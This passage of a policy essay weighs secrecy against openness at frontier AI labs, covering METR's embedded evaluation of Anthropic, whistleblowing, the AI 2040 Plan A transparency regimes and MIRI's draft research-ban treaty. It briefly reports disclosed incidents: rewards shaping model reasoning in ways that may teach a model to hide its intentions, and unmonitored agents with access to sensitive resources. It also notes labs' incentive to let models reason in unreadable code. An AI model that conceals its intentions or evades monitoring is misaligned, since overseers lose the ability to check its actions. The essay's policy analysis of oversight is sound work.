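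Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy breeds corruption. A 1982 order by President Reagan forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. Kantrowitz read this list as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts. He argued that such abuses spread as people see that they work and go unpunished. Because this takes time, he thought secret projects succeeded in the Second World War while their organisations were new and their members hadn't yet learned bad habits.

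Kantrowitz offered little evidence, and admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. His most interesting example is the NSA's objection to open research on codes. The agency feared that a few academics would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a small open effort to find things that large secret agencies abroad would miss, and asked why America's own secret agencies wouldn't miss such things too. GCHQ's early discovery of public-key cryptography is a counterexample, since a secret agency had the idea first. But GCHQ made little use of it, which is closer to what Kantrowitz would have predicted.

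Defenders of secrecy reply that listing its drawbacks doesn't show how much secrecy is best. The NSA and many defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades without obviously getting worse at it. The NSA also probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

These defenders favour *selective disclosure*, sharing information in whatever way helps well-meaning people most relative to dangerous ones. Often that means publishing it, because there are no real adversaries, they can't use the information or already have it, or there is no private way to reach the people who need it. In other cases, it means telling only some people. For example, a police agency that is better than terrorists at finding weak points would be unwise to publish its exercises.

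Much of this disagreement is about whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. Suppose that secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit and 4 units of harm a year. If the harm stays at 4, secrecy is worth keeping indefinitely. If it rises steadily by 1 unit a year, secrecy does more harm than good after six years, and after 12 years the total harm has cancelled out the total benefit. Nobody has measured this growth, and the leading AI labs have been secretive for too short a time to provide much evidence.

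Kantrowitz was worried about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market, so the fact that ordinary companies develop products in secret without collapsing is weaker evidence against him than it seems. Customers soon notice if a model is useless, but they may not notice if it has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab's secret safety work therefore faces less outside discipline than its secret product development.

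Selective disclosure seems better for AI methods than either general secrecy or general openness. But it answers Kantrowitz's objection only if someone other than the lab chooses who sees the information. Otherwise, a lab attached to a mistaken idea could show its work only to people who are unlikely to challenge it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can still require some redactions.

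METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research tested how well this kind of access works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

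Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions, but not most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

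A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because of the information's commercial sensitivity and its value to other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Redaction doesn't always hide something important. METR (2025) saw the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the cuts justified on balance. A reader who trusts METR therefore has some reason to accept the cuts without seeing the missing passages.

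The labs' demand to control what evaluators publish led to a dispute. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI held to it until at least 5 October, although both had recently promised evaluators independence. According to Stan, the companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab would take its secrets to another. Their ideas for preventing this included having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details.

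The fear of leaks is reasonable. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). To protect the labs' information, METR gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's answers (METR, 2026). These precautions also keep the researchers' colleagues from spotting mistakes.

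In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. It also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, so Anthropic could withdraw its access. METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't merely obedient, but the objection about power is correct, because an evaluator that can lose access by being too critical is a weaker check than one with a legal right to stay.

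### Regulators and whistleblowers

A regulator with the power to demand confidential reports wouldn't need a lab's permission. It could also compare several labs, which would be hard for an evaluator if each lab banned it from working at the others. But the public might see even less than METR publishes, and officials may lack the expertise to notice what a lab has left out. Kantrowitz was writing about secrecy in government, so his warning applies to regulators too. A regulator that has approved a dangerous model has a reason to hide the mistake.

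Whistleblowers can reveal what a lab hasn't told its evaluators or regulators. An employee may know which question an evaluator failed to ask. To report it, the employee needs protection from dismissal and lawsuits, and someone who may lawfully hear the secret details. A confidential channel to an expert body could provide both without making a training method public.

Strict compartmentalisation makes whistleblowing less likely to work. If 20 people know about a danger and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 14% if only three people know. Each employee may also see too little of the work to recognise the danger, and those who own shares in the company have a financial reason to stay quiet.

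| Measure | Unchecked safety claims | Too few safety researchers | Concentrated power | Insiders' self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside labs | Evaluators can check, but the public has to trust them | Adds a few people | May find secret loyalties, but leaves the lab's lead intact | Less of a problem if the lab can't choose, edit or remove them |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Officials can check if they have the expertise | Adds hardly anyone | Restrains the lab but gives the state more power | Harder for the lab to hide mistakes, but officials may hide their own |
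| Protected whistleblowing | Reveals only what employees notice | Adds nobody | May deter abuse | Works best against deliberate concealment |

The three measures work better together than separately, but none does much to reduce the shortage of safety researchers. To do that, labs would have to tell far more people what can go wrong.

### Keeping methods secret but not risks

Labs can often describe a risk without explaining how to build a better model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi recounts several alarming incidents that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The company had let training rewards influence its models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its intentions. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. None of this would help a rival much, but safety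 researchers can learn from it which failures to study, and other labs can learn which mistakes to avoid.

The private remark that Anthropic's speed-up might exceed a factor of two also revealed no technique. Rivals would have learned a little about the company's progress if it had been published, but they would have learned nearly as much from a public figure just below two. For estimates like this, a lab can publish its conclusion and range of uncertainty while keeping the supporting data private.

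The supporting data are harder to separate into methods and risks. A detailed account of how AI speeds up a lab's research would help outsiders judge whether progress is getting out of control, but it would also show competitors which uses of AI work best. A lab may also need to fix a weakness in its monitoring before giving details, but it can immediately disclose that the weakness exists and how serious it is.

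Critics of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme, thought an enemy could defeat it with decoys that looked like warheads. Kantrowitz proposed keeping the decoy designs secret but paying for open research on the underlying science. The researchers would have no access to the designs, so they couldn't leak them, and the public could learn whether the critics were right.

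For AI, outside researchers could similarly study deception, monitoring and loss of control in open-weight models, while labs kept their newest training methods secret. Some of this research would also improve capabilities, as Goodfire's work on false claims did. It might miss dangers that appear only in the most advanced models, and someone would still have to look inside the labs to find those.

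When evidence concerns both a method and a risk, someone has to decide whether to publish it. A lab has an interest in treating embarrassing evidence as a trade secret, so an arbitrator who could see the evidence and had no stake in the lab would be better placed to decide. METR's right to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence is a weaker safeguard, because the lab still chooses what to redact.

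## Agreements between labs and states in place of secrecy

Secrecy keeps a dangerous method from outsiders, but the lab that found the method can still use it. An agreement could restrict the lab as well. Labs or states could promise not to train certain models, or not to look for certain methods, and let each other check that they comply. If they kept their promises, there would be less dangerous knowledge to hide and fewer chances to use it.

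Agreements to hold back depend on each party knowing what the others are doing, which secrecy hides. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms hold back only if they can soon see whether their rivals are doing the same.

The two most detailed plans take opposite approaches to research. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, would publish nearly all of it. Researchers at MIRI would ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

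### A deal without trust

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the plan's designers for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe its aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and move both into data centres that either side can audit. China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

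The designers considered four regimes for the research. Each had to let the two governments verify each other's use of compute, protect model weights from theft by a state, and let the public use the best available models.

Under *total research transparency*, anyone can read almost everything that a frontier researcher can, including algorithms, code and experimental results. Members of the public can also buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on unfinished models. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other details stay inside the data centres, where even the company's own staff can't read them directly.

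To protect the weights, the research data centres limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. At that speed, it would take nearly 12 days to send a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, even if nobody else used the connection. A thousand pages of code would take a few seconds. Finished models are moved separately to other secure data centres, which run them for customers and release only their answers.

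Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. The public sees only reports that both sides have approved, possibly with redactions. The researchers can still leave the site and take what they remember with them.

*Algorithmic security* closes that gap by keeping the researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their outside communication. This is stricter than most of what RAND's experts proposed, even for their highest level of protection. Auditors can't even send out reports, because someone could hide parts of the model weights in the text. Outsiders can use the finished models but have to trust the auditors about everything else.

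The fourth regime is a *halt* to AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Governments enforce it through chip declarations and physical inspections, and inspectors don't need to see anyone's algorithms. The scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029. The group recommends total research transparency, but one of its members wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that a much longer halt "might even be better than Plan A".

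### How much would leak

The designers estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The estimates depend on what kind of progress researchers make. A new network design is easy to describe and copy, but a huge dataset can stay in the data centre even when the research is public.

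They call these figures very rough, and say they aren't security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. They also don't say how quickly the ideas would leak, although a two-year delay would be worth far more than a two-week one.

The table shows what the percentages could mean for a covert project that makes no discoveries of its own. It assumes that frontier algorithms improve threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years, and that the percentages apply to the logarithm of that gain.

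| Regime | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 9.1-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 4.7-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.6-fold |

On these assumptions, total research transparency gives the covert project nearly six times as much effective compute as algorithmic security, but only about twice as much as filtered transparency. Guarding the site achieves little if researchers are free to leave it, because they take what they know with them.

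The designers would counter leaks mainly by reducing the number of discoveries. If the agreement slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the covert project would gain about 2.3-fold in three years under total research transparency, not much more than it would if progress continued at full speed under algorithmic security. The two governments would also steer companies towards larger training runs and towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training exercises.

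Regulators may not be able to control progress so precisely. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* answers the charge of central planning by noting that the group proposes several markets in tradable permits. But it concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up through such markets, so officials would have to judge individual lines of research.

### Better rules and a weaker race

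The group favours openness mainly because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under any deal that lets research continue, officials have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to allow. If the research is confidential, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies the officials regulate. Officials could show the research to rival companies, which would readily report each other's recklessness, but all of them might oppose industry-wide rules.

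Publication would let anyone point out mistakes and would help courts and legislators check whether a regulator was treating companies fairly. Cotra adds that the rules could be simpler. Regulators wouldn't need to specify every edge case, because many informed outsiders could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule. METR's months of redactions make this approach appealing.

The group also expects openness to weaken the race between companies. Most models now reason in readable text, which helps people monitor them. A company might gain an advantage by letting its model reason in an internal code instead, so each has a reason to try this first. If everyone could see and copy the result, going first would bring little profit.

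That argument is good but incomplete. Commercial advantage isn't the only reason people make discoveries. Google published the transformer, and Joliot-Curie refused to delay his fission papers partly because he feared losing credit. A company with far more chips than its rivals could also profit from a method everybody knew, if the method worked best in large training runs. Publication would also reduce the reward for finding cheaper and safer methods, so the public might lose useful research along with the dangerous kind.

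The designers also acknowledge that a company required to publish everything may avoid tests that could make its models look bad and choose safety research that helps its reputation.

### What covert projects would gain

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reproduces a scene from the scenario in which researchers find a promising way for models to learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and non-profits all over the world notice it at once. The method would be very valuable, but it would also undermine safety checks that study a model before release, and any covert project would benefit from it. The governments could ban the method, but people who ignored the ban could still use it.

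A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wants nearly the opposite policy, in which researchers would need security clearances to learn advanced methods and would face criminal penalties for passing them on. China and the United States would also place officials in each other's labs. The critic fears that somebody will publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the critic quotes, thinks tens of thousands of actors could then train a superintelligence.

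Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. This is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found, but their figure covers past progress within one approach to AI. The critic is worried about a different approach, and the history of the transformer is little evidence of how much compute that approach would need.

A better reply is that the critic's policy would give the algorithm to the American and Chinese governments, the actors best able to run a large covert project. Either could break the deal without the other knowing. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

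Much of this disagreement is about hardware. If the next dangerous method needs a large data centre, governments that control the chips can let people read about it. But if it runs on a few ordinary computers, publishing it could be disastrous, and the safest policy is to stop people from looking for it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

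The upper limit is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. The treaty also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so an unmonitored cluster could exceed the lower limit but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

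Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the limits on compute would fail without it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²² in about 4.2 years, few enough that nobody will need permission. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues' work implies, the same drop would take about six years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible.

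Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Another jump of that size might leave governments little time to adjust the limits.

### Defining the banned research

Article VIII of the treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
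- ways to train a powerful model across scattered computers or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. A new international body would sort the restricted work into two classes. Governments would monitor *controlled* research and make it available for review. They would prevent *prohibited* research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The body could move the boundary as the field changed and extend the restrictions to approaches other than machine learning.

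The body would have to use a lot of judgement in applying the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Goodfire's method for reducing false claims is aimed at safety, but it could also make general training cheaper. Some methods help only in large training runs, which the treaty forbids, so the body would often have to classify a method without knowing how well it works.

Writing the rules could also create an attention hazard. A covert project could use a precise list of prohibited methods to learn which ones experts think are promising, but a vague list would leave honest researchers unsure what they may do. The drafters would let researchers ask the body about particular cases, which should help if the answers are confidential.

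The treaty also requires some secrecy. Someone doing permitted work may discover a prohibited method by accident, so each country has to provide a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. Officials would then hold a small collection of very dangerous ideas that they would have to protect from thieves and from their own governments.

### Checking what researchers do

Governments can count chips more easily than they can find out what people are thinking about. Article IX would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The officials would also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI labs.

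Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret effort, but admit that a search for a new kind of AI might involve only a few people using ordinary hardware.

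Inspectors could also check the training runs that the treaty permits. These runs would be limited to approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one would suggest that somebody had done banned research. But a careful cheat would keep the new algorithm out of any run that inspectors could see.

The treaty also relies on whistleblowers. It cancels any contract that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum. The drafters' precedent for rewarding researchers who stay away from dangerous work is the International Science and Technology Center, which has helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful employment since 1994. Doing the same for AI researchers would probably cost far more per person, given what companies pay them.

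If a country suspects a violation, it can ask for a *challenge inspection*. The host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and faces at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the treaty's executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites, but the veto power is a serious weakness in a treaty meant for governments that don't trust each other.

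AI systems that do research are a newer problem. The drafters wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence just by running. Models have since become good at small research tasks, though not at inventing new methods, so a treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what people ask permitted models to do, as well as how they train new ones. The drafters warned that such monitoring would be more invasive, and gave this as a reason not to delay a treaty.

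### What labs can agree among themselves

Labs could start more modestly, by supporting work on ways to pace AI progress. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter arguing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

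Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing evaluators inside every frontier lab, common limits on the rate of progress for labs in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would slow the use of AI to build better AI. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

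These proposals would let each lab keep its methods secret but restrict how it uses them. The domestic plan in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stricter version of the same delay: labs could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Another option in the plan would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research.

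Under that second option, companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety research. Auditors would then hardly need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start at about 5% of compute, in case companies spent it all on capabilities anyway, and would allow exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design. It adds that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal.

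Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements between labs, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In early September, state lawmakers nevertheless called on the labs to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks.

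Even a lawful agreement might serve its members more than the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. A law that applied to every lab would avoid the antitrust problem and could give outsiders a say in the terms, though the leading companies would still lobby over the details.

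### The regimes compared

| Regime | Verification | Covert projects | Lost benefits | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone can study the records | Get most new ideas | Less reward for useful research | Companies lose trade secrets, and the United States loses much of its lead |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors from both countries | Get perhaps half of new ideas | Outside researchers see little | Companies keep more of their secrets |
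| Algorithmic security | Auditors whom outsiders have to trust | Get few new ideas | Slower research by isolated staff | Few researchers may accept the conditions |
| Halt with research bans | Feasible for chips, hard for small groups of researchers | Get almost no new ideas, but face a frontier that stands still | No better general models, perhaps for decades | Needs far more alarm among governments |
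| Pacing rules for labs | Evaluators inside labs | Continue as before, with less to steal | Some delay | Closest to what companies already support |

The third column doesn't show one difficulty with a halt. Under Plan A, the permitted projects keep improving, so a covert project has to keep up with them to become a threat. Under a halt, even a slow and badly equipped covert project may eventually get ahead, because everyone else has stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between letting a covert project succeed and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

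Neither ambitious plan is likely to be adopted soon. Cotra, who would like total research transparency, calls it "a very tall order". MIRI's drafters say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet and propose building up to it in stages. They also estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Pacing rules are more realistic, but they offer little protection against a state that doesn't take part. They work better as a first step, especially if governments use the time to learn how to check each other's data centres, since all the international regimes depend on that. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare methods of verification. The two countries could begin this work without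 revealing any algorithms or deciding whether to publish or ban them.
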